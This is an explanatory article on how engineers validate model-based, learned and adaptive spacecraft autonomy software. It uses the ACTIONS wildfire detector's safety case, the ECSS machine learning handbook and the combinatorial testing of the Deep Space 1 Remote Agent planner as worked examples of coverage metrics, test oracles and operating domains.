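# Validating Learned and Adaptive Components in Spacecraft Autonomy: Coverage Metrics, Model Completeness and Uncertainty

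## What is validated, and why spacecraft make it hard

Spacecraft autonomy is the ability of a spacecraft to achieve its goals without outside control. Most of it comes from software that plans activities, diagnoses faults, interprets camera images or steers the vehicle. Before such software flies, engineers have to decide whether it will do what the mission needs. They base that decision on a validation campaign, the whole set of tests, simulations and analyses they run on the software. The decision is difficult for any flight software, but more so when the software works out actions that no engineer wrote down, learns its behaviour from data, or changes itself during the flight.

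The definition of autonomy comes from NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018), a catalogue of the abilities and engineering methods that autonomous systems need. The taxonomy also distinguishes autonomy from artificial intelligence, although an autonomous system may use AI methods.

### Model-based, learned and adaptive components

A model-based component reasons from an explicit, hand-written description of the spacecraft, called the domain model. The model sets out the states the spacecraft can be in, the activities it can carry out and the constraints among them, such as that the camera must be on before it takes a picture. A general-purpose search program derives a sequence of actions from the model. *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* (Pecheur, 2000) explains that this approach is attractive because the component infers its responses, including to situations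 that nobody foresaw at design time. With conventional control code, engineers must anticipate every combination of events and write a response to it, and there are soon too many combinations to handle.

NASA flew such software, the Remote Agent, on the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. *Modeling Considerations for Developing Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft and Simulators* (Agia, Casadesus Vila and colleagues, 2024) reports that onboard planning and scheduling later ran on the Earth Observing-1 satellite, and that newer software for executing task plans ran on the small space telescope ASTERIA. A more recent related system is ASTRA, a payload from NASA's Stennis Space Center. Underwood, Figueroa and colleagues (2025) describe it as combining digital twins (software replicas of a system) with fault diagnosis and mission management. NASA announced in July 2024 that ASTRA had achieved its primary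 mission in orbit.

A learned component gets its behaviour from data or simulated experience, and engineers normally freeze it before flight. Many learned components are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable values that are set during training. In reinforcement learning, the training program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for good outcomes and adjusts the values to make higher-reward actions more likely. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) follows a controller trained this way from simulation to tests in orbit, where it was used for attitude control, which means keeping the spacecraft pointed in the right direction.

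Whether a learned component counts as validated in flight depends on the definition used. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu et al., 2026) sorts 203 papers on spacecraft applications by their main type of validation. It reserves "on-orbit validation" for cases where the trained controller ran on board and used real flight measurements to affect control or mission decisions. Running the network on a flight-type processor on the ground does not qualify, nor does checking that its software fits the spacecraft's interfaces.

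An adaptive component changes its parameters or its model while it operates. In the 2000s, for example, NASA flew the NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter, with a neural network that kept adjusting the flight controls in the air to keep the aircraft controllable after a simulated control-surface failure.

Engineers can read a domain model line by line to look for a wrong or missing constraint, although the search program may still fail to find a plan that exists. They can't check a trained network this way. *A Practical Framework* lists the resulting problems as the gap between simulation and reality, an opaque decision process and unpredictable behaviour in novel situations. An adaptive component can also keep changing after it passes its tests, so the tested version may no longer be in control a month later.

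### The terms of a validation campaign

Verification checks that a component meets its written requirements, for example that a planner always answers within its time limit. Validation checks that it does what the mission needs in the conditions it will meet, for example that the plans bring back usable pictures from a real flyby. A component can pass verification and still fail validation. Engineers had formally verified Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station, using mathematical logic to show that it behaved correctly. On the station, however, a fault made the readings from sensors in its rotating joints indistinguishable from high-torque data. *A Review of Verification and Validation for Space Autonomous Systems* (Cardoso, Kourtis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the control system froze for safety and waited for instructions from Houston.

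Suppose a spacecraft has to approach a dead satellite, and its software estimates the distance from camera images. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which engineers claim the software works. Here it might be distances from one kilometre down to ten metres, with the Sun behind the camera. A test oracle is a procedure that decides whether the outcome of a test is correct. A simulator holds the true distance, so the oracle could be a short program that fails any estimate more than 5% out. An oracle for a planner is harder to write because many different plans can be acceptable.

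A coverage metric is the fraction of a defined set of items that the tests have exercised:

coverage = items exercised ÷ items defined

If the engineers divide the ranges of distance and Sun angle into ten bands each, they have 100 combinations, and tests that fall in 63 of them give 63% coverage. Test completeness means the tests have exercised every item in the chosen coverage metric. Model completeness means the model contains everything in the spacecraft and its environment that matters to the claim.

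In a closed-loop test, the component's outputs change the inputs it receives next. Replaying recorded pictures to the distance software is an open-loop test, because a bad estimate does not affect the next picture. In flight, a bad estimate causes a bad thruster firing, the camera takes its next picture from the wrong place, and the error may then shrink or grow. The Remora mission closed this loop in orbit when Starfish Space and Impulse Space carried out an autonomous rendezvous with a single lightweight camera as the only sensor, as Bergin (2025) reported in *Starfish Space announce Autonomous Rendezvous and Proximity mission success with Impulse Space*. Similarly, Lu and colleagues want engineers to distinguish properties of a learned controller's network from properties of the complete spacecraft with the network in the loop.

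Uncertainty comes in two forms that need to be handled differently. Aleatory uncertainty is variation that more knowledge would not remove, such as the random noise in each camera frame. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing how fast the dead satellite tumbles. Ten thousand more simulator runs will show the effect of the noise very well, but they will not correct a wrong tumble rate in the simulator. Watching the satellite for an hour might provide the data to correct it.

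### Why nobody can test everything

Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) noted in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* that the planner and its domain model had billions of possible inputs and outputs. Just thirty on/off conditions give 2³⁰ combinations, about 1.07 billion, and testing one per second would take 34 years. Software that processes images has far more possible inputs. A 64 by 64 pixel grey image with 256 brightness levels per pixel has 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible versions, a number with nearly ten thousand digits. Almost all of these are noise that no camera would record, but excluding them requires someone to define which images are realistic.

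Pecheur gave further reasons why autonomous software is hard to test by ordinary means. On a conventional spacecraft, people on the ground trigger each command sequence, so testers can connect at the same point and run the sequences one by one. Autonomous software closes its control loops on board, which leaves no convenient place to do this. It must also respond to any combination of events, whereas a conventional design leaves unusual combinations to human experts. Its response can depend on earlier events, particularly in an adaptive system. When parts of the program run concurrently, small differences in timing can also produce different behaviour from identical inputs, so a test that passes once may fail when repeated.

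Mathematical proof can cover every state of a model at once, but Pecheur cautioned that any such result assumes the model reflects the real design. According to *A Practical Framework*, formal methods for neural networks also remain limited to state spaces too small and time horizons too short for complex spacecraft control. Engineers must therefore test a sample of the possible cases and argue that it represents the rest, using coverage metrics to support that argument.

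### What spaceflight adds

Makers of cars and aircraft face the same arithmetic, but they can drive or fly the product for a long time, watch it closely and step in when something goes wrong, which spacecraft engineers mostly cannot do.

A signal takes up to about 20 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, according to Pecheur, so a spacecraft there may wait some 40 minutes after an event for even the fastest reply. A spacecraft behind a planet has no contact with Earth at all. Crowded radio networks are a newer reason for moving decisions on board. NASA cites them in support of AstroNav, navigation software it plans to demonstrate in lunar orbit on the CAPSTONE 02 mission, which is targeted to launch in late 2027.

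Delay also prevents anyone from checking a decision and intervening before the spacecraft acts on it. Smith and colleagues gave this as the reason for testing their planner so extensively. The planner could do harm by producing an incorrect plan or no plan at all.

Spacecraft get few test flights because launches are expensive, many science spacecraft are one of a kind, and the first flight is often the mission itself. As of 2024, Agia and colleagues knew of no spacecraft that had shown end-to-end autonomy in deep space for long stretches of a mission and under complex interactions with its surroundings. Time for testing on the ground is also limited. Cardoso and colleagues describe the system tests of the Mars rover Curiosity, which went through mission-like scenarios such as the rover's first day on the surface. The team had limited time for these tests and focused them on high- and medium-priority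 objectives.

Good testbeds are scarce, especially ones that represent the whole spacecraft. Detailed simulators exist for navigation, heat, power, guidance and radio links, but mostly as separate tools. Agia and colleagues knew of none that combined the core subsystems in one simulation. Some missions build detailed integrated models during construction, as the James Webb Space Telescope did for its structure, temperature and optics, but the teams that develop autonomy do not use them. Simulating subsystems separately can miss conflicts between them. For example, a spacecraft that turns its solar panels to the Sun may turn its camera away from its target, and a simulator of the power system alone would not reveal this. Hardware testbeds are also incomplete. Lu and colleagues mention an optical bench on which software processes real camera images but the spacecraft's motion is still simulated.

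The environment may be poorly known. Asteroids and comets are small and far from any telescope, so astronomers often lack accurate values for their orbits, rotation and physical properties. Their gravity is weak, and their irregular shapes make it uneven. A team testing software for such a destination has to assume much of what it models. Adding detail to the model only partly helps. Agia and colleagues point out that an accurate onboard model may depend on quantities the spacecraft cannot measure, or need more computing power than it carries.

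NASA's 2018 taxonomy already listed, under "Engineering and Integrity", the challenge of characterising how a system behaves when its operating environment is "largely unknown", when it can adapt to its surroundings, or both. Its examples of verification and validation methods included uncertainty propagation analysis, which calculates how uncertainty in the inputs affects uncertainty in the result. Suppose a thruster delivers a course correction of 10 metres per second with an error of 1%. The error in speed is 0.1 metres per second, and after ten days of coasting the spacecraft is about 86 kilometres from where it should be. Real analyses usually treat many such errors together by running a simulation thousands of times, each time drawing every input at random from its own range. For an asteroid that no spacecraft has visited, those ranges are partly guesswork.

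### A mission without ground commands

AstroForge, a Californian company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to launch a spacecraft in 2027 that will complete its whole mission after separation from the rocket "without a single command from the ground" (quoted in Wall, 2026). According to Футуро's Ukrainian translation of Wall's article (2026), a control system called Solo will make decisions in real time on top of the company's existing flight software, which is deterministic and uses physical models. The spacecraft, Autonomy-1, will fly in Earth orbit and send down telemetry and scientific data, and engineers will be able to monitor Solo and study its decisions.

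The company has reason to want less dependence on the ground. It lost its previous spacecraft, Odin, after communication problems in 2025. *Odin't*, AstroForge's account of that mission, describes one ground station that transmitted with the wrong polarisation and another that had incorrect pointing coordinates. But operators also use ground commands to rescue a spacecraft when its software goes wrong. In 1999, controllers stopped the Remote Agent when it locked up in flight and restarted it two days later. If AstroForge keeps to its plan, Solo will have no such help, so confidence in its software will have to rest much more on evidence gathered before launch.

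Part of that evidence is to come from an earlier flight, DeepSpace-2, a mission to a near-Earth asteroid. Solo will run on it in "shadow mode", receiving the spacecraft's real data and making decisions that the spacecraft will not execute. This exposes the software to real sensors at little risk. But the test is open-loop. Solo's decisions cannot affect the data it receives next, so small misjudgements cannot build up. The test will also take place in deep space, whereas Solo is meant to operate in Earth orbit.

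By early December 2026 neither spacecraft had flown, and the gap between their planned launches had narrowed. DeepSpace-2 was to leave in 2026 on the Falcon 9 rocket that carries IM-3, Intuitive Machines' third Moon lander. Foust (2026) reported in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* that IM-3 had slipped into 2027, and NASA's launch schedule now lists it for early that year, according to Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026). Autonomy-1 has a place on the first flight of Stoke Space's new rocket, Nova. Stoke is also targeting early 2027, as Dinner (2026) wrote in *Stoke Space raises $1 billion for fully reusable rockets*. First flights of new rockets often run late, and a delay to Nova could widen the gap again. If both dates hold, though, AstroForge may have only weeks to learn from the DeepSpace-2 rehearsal, and the order of the two flights could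 reverse.

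## Stating the claim and the conditions to be covered

Engineers need a claim specific enough for a test result to contradict, such as "over Oregon in daylight, the detector finds at least 95% of wildfires wider than 30 metres". This claim has an operating domain (Oregon, daylight, fires wider than 30 metres) and a pass criterion (95%). Testing it also requires an oracle, a way to know where the fires really were. Engineers have to settle all this before they calculate coverage, because the items they count come from the operating domain.

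The Oregon example is based on ACTIONS, a project that developed a neural network to detect wildfires on board small satellites. When the network finds a fire, the satellite sends a text alert of about 5 kilobytes before the image, which is about 20 megabytes. The University of York's *Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)* describes the detector as one of the project's two applications. The other runs on the ground and maps burnt areas.

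In *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) published a safety case for a wildfire detector, including its data decisions and failed tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. This one follows AMLAS, a process for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. Its six stages cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each contributes part of the safety case. Hawkins and colleagues knew of no earlier safety case for a learned component that was as fully developed. The detector had not flown when they published.

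### From hazards to pass criteria

The team started from the hazards of the whole alert service, in which emergency services might miss a fire or go to one that does not exist. To control these hazards, the service had to locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, identify 95% of the active wildfires that the satellite's instrument captured, and raise no more than 52 false alarms a month. These requirements would also apply to a detector without machine learning. The three-hour limit depends mainly on how often a satellite passes over and how fast it can transmit, so the team did not assign it to the network.

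They translated the other requirements into measurable properties of the network's output, a mask that marks each pixel as fire or not fire. The 200-metre requirement became a rule that every pixel marked as fire must lie less than six pixels outside the real fire. Six pixels are 180 metres if each pixel is 30 metres wide. At 10 metres per pixel, the finest resolution planned for the instrument, they would be 60 metres, so the rule would need rewriting for finer resolutions.

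Two other requirements changed in meaning. The network had to find 95% of fires that meet the Schroeder conditions, a published threshold for labelling active fires in satellite data. This excluded fainter fires, although the service is meant to catch fires early. The limit of 52 false alarms came from FIRMS, NASA's existing fire-alert service, which produces about that many among roughly 5,000 detections a month across the United States. ACTIONS applied the same limit to Oregon alone. If the satellites found 200 real fires there in a month, 52 false alarms would be about a fifth of all alerts, compared with about 1% for FIRMS.

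### Dividing the operating domain

Next, engineers list the parameters that could affect the result. In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson recommend tests that relate to the system's real use. For a self-driving car, they consider changes in the weather more meaningful than changes in image contrast. Engineers then give each parameter a range and divide it into equivalence classes, within which they expect the component to behave similarly, so a few tests can represent each class. The team that tested the Remote Agent's planner also worked from a table of parameters and values.

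The ACTIONS table, slightly condensed, was as follows.

| Parameter | Classes in scope | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Land type | Temperate rainforest, agricultural, urban, industrial, grassland | Desert, sea |
| Fire size (side of a square) | 30–60 m, 60–90 m, 90 m or more | Under 30 m |
| Fire intensity | Above the Schroeder conditions, far above them | Below them |
| Cloud cover | None, under 25%, 25–50%, 50–80%, over 80% | |
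| Time of day | 7–9 am, 12–2 pm, 4–6 pm | Night |
| Season | Winter, spring, summer, autumn | |

The classes in scope give 5 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 1,800 combinations. The team also required images without fires, to test for false alarms. Fire size and intensity do not apply to these images, so they add 5 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 300 combinations.

Engineers should remove combinations that are impossible or have no clear right answer, and write down the reason for each. ACTIONS excluded whole classes, such as night, but not particular combinations. In Oregon the December Sun sets at about half past four, so most of the "winter, 4–6 pm" combination is night. A 30-metre fire under 90% cloud may be undetectable from orbit.

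The time classes also have gaps. Landsat-8, the satellite that supplied the training images, crosses the equator at about 10 am local solar time on every daytime pass, which falls between the first two classes. If the classes are applied strictly, none of its images fit any of the 1,800 combinations. The project's own satellites were to fly in similar orbits, so the table may leave out the hour at which they would take many of their pictures.

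A missing parameter is harder to notice than a gap in a range. During development, the network failed to mark large areas of active fire because its training images contained too few fires cut off by the image edge. The satellite would split each large image into small tiles, often dividing a fire between them. The engineers corrected this by cutting the training images into smaller tiles. But the table has no parameter for whether the tile edge cuts through a fire, so tests could have covered every combination using only fires wholly inside a tile, and coverage would still have been 100%.

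The class boundaries are another weak point. Hawkins and colleagues explain why cloud and fire size matter, but offer no measurements to show that the network behaves alike at 26% and 49% cloud. The independent test images fall into different classes: no cloud, under 10% cloud and over 50% cloud, with fires either under 30 metres or over 100 metres long. The small fires are therefore below the size in scope, and the images include no fires in the two middle size classes and no cloud cover between 10% and 50%. A team can check a boundary by testing at many points across the range and splitting any class in which performance changes.

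### Separating the test data

A network can score well on its training images and still perform poorly on new ones. ACTIONS therefore used separate sets of images for training, for tests during development and for final verification. The training images and the first internal test set came from one collection of Landsat-8 images of South America taken in 2018. A second internal test set showed Oregon but had no labels, so the developers compared its images with the network's masks by eye.

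Another organisation gathered the verification images, and the developers did not know which ones contained fires. The organisation chose one region for each land type: New Zealand for temperate rainforest, North Dakota for farmland, greater Tokyo for cities, southern New England for industry and the Canadian prairies for grassland. This tests whether the network works in new places. But with only one region per type, a failure in Tokyo could be due to cities in general or to something particular to Tokyo.

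The verification team varied its images across five land types, three cloud levels and three fire-size conditions, including no fire, which allow at most 45 combinations. Its selection criteria did not include season, time of day or fire intensity. The engineers had required the training data to include samples of combinations of all the classes in scope. Their evaluation describes the variety and "good balance" of the images but does not give the number of combinations filled, so nobody can calculate a coverage figure from it.

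### Fixing the threshold and the oracle

For the first internal test set, the developers compared each mask with the label for the same tile. They divided the area where the two agreed by the total area either one covered, so a perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. They did this for fire and non-fire pixels, and the average over 1,000 tiles was 0.93.

The requirements, however, concern missed fires and false alarms, so the developers needed cut-offs to turn scores into counts. They chose the cut-offs after analysing the scores. A fire counted as missed if its score was below 0.3, and a tile counted as a false alarm if its non-fire score was below 0.99. With these cut-offs, there were eight missed fires and no false alarms.

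The count of zero false fires does not mean that the network marked no pixels wrongly. A tile has 48 × 48 = 2,304 pixels, and in a tile without any fire, the network could wrongly mark 23 of them and still score just over 0.99. At 30 metres per pixel, this is a false fire of about two hectares, while the smallest real fire in scope fills a single pixel. For missed fires, the developers divided the eight misses by all 1,000 tiles and concluded that the network had found 99.2% of fires, but they should have divided by the number of tiles that contained fires. If there were fewer than 160 of those, the network missed more than the 5% allowed.

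Engineers can avoid the first problem by deriving the cut-off from the requirement before they see any results. If any marked patch would trigger an alert in service, any wrongly marked patch should count as a false alarm in the test.

The oracle can also be wrong. A program produced the labels in the South American collection by applying a set of conditions to seven of the wavelength bands in each image. Nobody corrected the labels by hand, and Hawkins and colleagues expected some to wrongly mark intense heat in cities as fire. A network trained on such labels may learn the same mistake, which will then count as correct in any test that uses labels from the same program.

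The network's failure on the independent images fits this pattern. The verification team had located real fires through the FIRMS database instead of relying on the old labels. The network produced many false detections on every urban image. Hawkins and colleagues do not give a cause, but the labels are an obvious possible cause. Only one image outside cities failed, because the mask was misaligned with the fire, and they could not explain the misalignment.

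Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the safety case should list urban areas as a limitation of use. This is better than hiding the failure in an average, but it narrows the claim. If tests had covered 900 of the original 1,800 combinations, none of them urban, removing the urban class would leave 1,440 combinations and raise coverage from 50% to 62.5% without any new tests. Engineers should therefore publish the exclusions next to the coverage figure. They also need a way to suppress or flag alerts over cities, where a missed fire could endanger many people.

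In the last round of tests, the team ran the detector on hardware with simulated satellite passes over Oregon. They had hoped to use FIRMS as the oracle, but its satellite took its images at a different time from Landsat-8, and fires change. Instead, people judged the results by eye, applying three standards for doubtful pixels to the same network output. The generous standard gave no missed fires or false alarms, the moderate one gave 4 missed fires and 27 false alarms, and the critical one gave 7 and 96.

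Hawkins and colleagues considered the limit of 52 false alarms met under the first two standards and "marginally missed" under the critical one. But the 96 false alarms under the critical standard are nearly twice the limit. The limit is also monthly, whereas they describe the detections as coming from a single pass. Two passes with 27 false alarms each would exceed it.

### What European guidance asks for

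In 2024, the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) published its *Machine learning handbook*, which gives guidance for European space projects. ECSS is a joint effort of the European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and industry associations. The handbook contains recommendations, not binding requirements.

ECSS advises engineers to define the operating domain and compare the data with it, including worst cases and rare combinations. They should then split the data into training, validation and test sets. The validation set is used to tune the settings of the training process, which is a narrower meaning of "validation" than elsewhere. Common splits are 80-10-10 or 70-20-10 per cent for fewer than 10,000 samples, and 98-1-1 becomes reasonable above a million. Engineers should use the test set only once, on the best candidate, and keep artificially altered copies of images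 out of it.

These percentages do not ensure coverage. Ten per cent of 10,000 images is 1,000, too few to put even one in each of the 1,800 ACTIONS combinations. ECSS asks that each set properly represent all the cases the model must handle, but leaves engineers to decide how many samples that takes.

For model testing, ECSS recommends measuring performance separately on important parts of the domain, such as images in dim light. Separate measurements can reveal a failure limited to images of cities, for example. ECSS also suggests testing with inputs from outside the domain, added noise, inputs designed to cause wrong outputs, and flipped bits in the network's stored parameters to imitate the effects of radiation.

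ECSS considers equivalence classes impractical for learned components in general, because the models and their inputs are too complex. It points instead to statistical testing, in which a program draws many test cases at random from a probability model. The PASSIONS Consortium's *Software Product Assurance for Autonomous On-Board Software* (2023), a study for ESA, gives a reason for caution: a network may produce very different outputs for two inputs that look alike to a person. Hawkins and colleagues also call traditional coverage metrics meaningless for machine learning, even though they built a table of classes. The table is still useful for finding conditions with no data. But one correct answer in a class is weak evidence about the rest of the class, so a team needs many samples per class and a separate pass rate for each class.

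The handbook also covers metrics that count the neurons a test set activates. ECSS describes these as a proxy for how effective the test data are and lists three tools, but sets no minimum percentage for them or for coverage of combinations of operating conditions. A project that reports 70% coverage therefore cannot cite the handbook to show that 70% is enough.

ECSS does offer a rule of thumb for accuracy, based on the F1 score. This combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of real cases found:

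F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

ECSS regards a score above 0.9 as very good and suggests discarding models below 0.8, but warns that the acceptable level depends on the application. A fire detector with 97% precision and 85% recall scores 0.906, which counts as very good by this rule, yet it would miss three times as many fires as ACTIONS allowed.

### Criticality and the safety cage

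The amount of evidence a component needs depends on the harm it could do. ECSS sorts software into categories A to D by how severe a failure would be and whether anything else would compensate for it. The handbook excludes category A, which includes software that has no backup and whose failure could kill someone.

One of its examples is a lunar lander whose network estimates the distance to the surface and so determines when the engines fire. If they fire too late, the lander crashes and the mission is lost. The network would be in category B if nothing compensated for its errors. A second, conventional distance estimate could move the network down to category C, but the backup software would then have to meet category B requirements.

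ECSS recommends placing such a network in a "safety cage", a form of runtime assurance in which rules and monitors intervene before the network's output can lead to a catastrophe. In the lander, the cage would compare the network's estimate with the conventional one and check whether the incoming data resemble the data used in training and testing. It could also give the conventional estimate more weight as the lander nears the ground. The rules have to be strict enough to stop dangerous outputs without making the network useless. ECSS advises against using machine learning in the cage itself, because this could add new ways to fail.

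### Work since the handbook

ECSS lists no revision of the first issue, dated 15 November 2024. Some of the missing numbers might come from ESA's other studies. The PASSIONS Consortium had already proposed quality metrics with target values that depend on criticality, and wanted to make mathematical proof mandatory for highly critical components. But in its own trials, it found the available proof tools too immature for industrial use, and by November 2023 nobody had applied the whole method to a real case.

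ESA has since funded a project by KP Labs, Airbus Defence and Space and ESTEC, the agency's technical centre, to develop a plan, recommendations and software for validating machine learning. The partners will test them on detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry, navigating by camera and observing the Earth, and they see the work as a step towards extending the handbook. The project's website has sections for code and publications, but both are still empty.

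## Choosing tests by combinations of conditions: the Remote Agent planner

The six parameters in the ACTIONS wildfire table give 1,800 combinations of conditions. A team that cannot test them all could instead test every pair of values, such as every land type with every cloud level and every cloud level with every season. The table has 198 of these pairs, and 25 well-chosen tests can cover them all. Testers call this all-pairs or pairwise testing. The team that tested the Remote Agent's planner for Deep Space 1 used it in the late 1990s and recorded which bugs it caught and which it missed.

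### Pairs, triples and t-way coverage

All-pairs testing is t-way testing with t = 2, where t is the number of parameters considered together. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, a draft white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define combinatorial coverage in terms of value combinations. For the parameters distance and Sun angle, one value combination is "distance 100 metres, Sun behind the camera".

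t-way coverage = t-way value combinations in at least one test ÷ all t-way value combinations

With n parameters of v values each, there are C(n, t) × vᵗ value combinations, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t parameters out of n.

Take the software that estimates the distance to a dead satellite, and suppose that four parameters affect it, each with a low, medium and high value. There are 3⁴ = 81 combinations of all four. There are six ways to choose two parameters, with nine value combinations each, so there are 54 pairs. One test contains six pairs, so nine tests can cover all 54 only if no pair occurs twice. These nine manage it:

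| Test | Distance | Sun angle | Tumble rate | Camera temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 2 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 3 | Low | High | High | High |
| 4 | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| 5 | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| 6 | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| 7 | High | Low | High | Medium |
| 8 | High | Medium | Low | High |
| 9 | High | High | Medium | Low |

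There are 4 × 27 = 108 triples. Each test contains four, so the nine tests cover 36 of them. The tests cover 100% of pairs, 33% of triples and 11% of combinations of all four parameters. Suppose the software fails only when the distance and Sun angle are low and the tumble rate is high. Only Test 1 has a low distance and a low Sun angle, and its tumble rate is low, so all nine tests pass. Covering every triple takes 27 tests.

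The case for testing combinations of no more than two conditions is empirical. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker cite a series of studies in which one or two parameters caused most software failures, and larger combinations caused progressively fewer. Those studies concern conventional software. *TestifAI* (2026), which presents a testing method for deep learning, assumes the same pattern.

### The planner and its twenty parameters

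The Remote Agent had three main components: a planner, an executive that carried out the plans by sending commands to the flight software, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone that looked for faults. The domain model described a routine cruise, in which the probe fired its ion engine for long periods, pausing the engine every few days to photograph asteroids for navigation and to communicate with Earth.

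The planner took a set of goals, the spacecraft's state and a start time, and built a plan by trial and error. When a choice led to a conflict, it backtracked, undoing the choice and trying another. Smith and colleagues point out that the time such a search takes can grow exponentially, so there will always be inputs for which a plan exists but the planner cannot find it in time. They therefore wanted to show that the planner would find a plan for all of the most likely inputs and a high proportion of the rest.

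Twenty parameters described the planner's input. Some, such as whether the camera was healthy, had only a few possible values, while others, such as the plan's start time or the duration of a turn, had many. For those with many, a test engineer picked values that seemed likely to lie on important boundaries or, without a strong intuition, picked a high, a middle and a low value. The start time got ten values, turn duration got six (from 30 seconds to 20 minutes), and most other parameters got two or three. These values give about 31 billion combinations, including impossible ones.

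The all-pairs set made this manageable because its size grows slowly. For k parameters with v values each, the number of tests is proportional to (v/2) log₂ k, so going from 20 parameters to 80 increases it by less than half. The formula describes growth for large numbers of parameters and does not give an exact count. For the four parameters in the example above, it gives 3, but at least nine tests are needed.

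All-pairs tests have a practical drawback. Each one differs from the normal mission plan, the baseline, in several values at once, so when the planner failed, the testers often could not tell why. They added an all-values set, which started from a baseline case known to produce a valid plan and changed one parameter at a time. If parameter i has vᵢ values, this set needs

1 + Σ(vᵢ − 1)

cases: the baseline itself and one case for every other value. For the 20 parameters this comes to 54. When one of these cases failed, the changed value was to blame. When an all-pairs case failed, the testers first assumed that it had the same cause as a failed all-values case with which it shared a value, and investigated further only if it still failed after the developers had fixed that bug.

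Mission rules excluded some combinations. For instance, a 12-hour plan meant to build confidence never used the ion engine. The team generated separate sets of cases for three groups of rules, which produced 126 all-pairs and 119 all-values cases. Another 22 cases tested the planner's interfaces, bringing the total to 267. Smith and colleagues give the total as 289. The difference is 22, so they may have counted the interface cases twice, but they do not explain it. *Remote Agent Experiment*, NASA's validation report on the flight by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, gives a third figure of about 269 planner tests, which the team repeated for six software releases.

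### Two oracles and six weeks of work

One trivial oracle failed a case if the planner did not produce a plan within the time limit. The other checked whether the plan was correct. It needed a standard other than the domain model, because an error in the model could make a wrong plan look correct. The team wrote a small set of requirements in formal logic and asked spacecraft engineers to check English translations of them. The oracle tested each plan against the logical version.

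The correctness oracle also translated the domain model's constraints into logic and checked that the plan satisfied them. A typical constraint is "if the plan contains activity A, it also contains activity B at a certain time relative to A". With both checks, a plan that satisfied the model but broke a requirement would indicate an error in the model. Smith and colleagues admitted that the method was not foolproof, since the list of requirements could be incomplete or a translation could be wrong.

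A full test cycle took 5.6 work-weeks. Updating and debugging the test cases and tools took 3 weeks, reviewing the results took 1.5, and filing and closing bug reports took 1. Running the tests and the oracles took only 0.1, about half a day, so faster computers would hardly have let the team handle more cases. A new release arrived every six to eight weeks, so the team could handle about ten cases per working day.

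Much of the work came from changes to the planner's inputs and interfaces, some of which the developers made without telling the testers. Outdated test cases then gave the planner unintended inputs, so a test could fail when the intended case would have passed, or the reverse. The oracles also reported failures without their causes. If the planner found no plan in fifty cases, there could be one bug or as many as fifty, and someone had to read the search records to find out.

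### Which bugs the tests found

Smith and colleagues sorted the known bugs by type and by the tests that had revealed them:

| Type of bug | All-values tests | Added by all-pairs tests | Other means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time (convergence) | 20 | 12 | 1 | 33 |
| Incorrect plan (correctness) | 37 | 5 | 9 | 51 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 | 52 |
| Engine (the search program) | 22 | 5 | 30 | 57 |
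| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 | 193 |

"Other means" covers the 22 interface tests and bugs people came across during development. Together, the all-pairs and all-values sets found 74 of the 84 convergence and correctness bugs (88%), but only 55 of the 109 interface and engine bugs (about half). The difference is understandable, since the testers chose parameters to vary the planning problem and not, for example, the format of the files the programs exchanged.

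These percentages are shares of the known bugs. The total excludes any undiscovered bugs, so the true detection rates may be lower.

The all-pairs tests found 25 bugs that the all-values tests had missed, in addition to the 104 those tests had found. Smith and colleagues inferred that many bugs show up under many different combinations, so changing one value at a time is often enough, and that testing triples would add even fewer bugs, though they had no data on triples. Pairs were needed for 12 of the 32 convergence bugs that the two sets found, but for only 5 of the 42 correctness bugs. This is probably because the planner tends to run out of time when several constraints interact, and changing a single value is less likely to cause that.

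### A bug that depended on three values

Neither set of tests revealed one convergence problem, which the team found by luck while integrating the software. It depended on the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next opportunity to photograph asteroids, and the duration of the turn from the engine's firing direction to the first asteroid. Such a problem might arise, for example, when the start-up and the turn together take slightly longer than the time available. Smith and colleagues note that an equation relating the three quantities would identify the critical values.

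As the team explained, all-pairs tests do not reliably include a particular triple. But testing every triple of the selected values might not have been enough either, because all three quantities are continuous and the critical values could have fallen between the few the engineer had picked. The list of 20 parameters also had no separate entry for the engine's start-up time, although one parameter set a minimum duration for activities in general.

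An error in a parameter's range also caused the tests to miss a problem. The testers had assumed that a turn took at most 20 minutes, but Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that real turns could take more than an hour. A long turn makes planning harder because it leaves less time for everything else. The all-pairs set combined each of its six turn durations with every permitted value of every other parameter, but none of those durations was long enough to expose the problem.

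### The late change of mission plan

The team had tested mainly variations of two baseline plans, one lasting 12 hours and the other six days. In March 1999, two months before the flight, the Deep Space 1 project ruled out the six-day plan. It did not want the Remote Agent to switch the camera off after each use, because of possible thermal effects, and it could allow only about 12 hours of engine thrust if the probe was to stay on course for an asteroid encounter in July. The team responded with a two-day plan that kept the same types of goals and general structure but dropped five goals and changed others.

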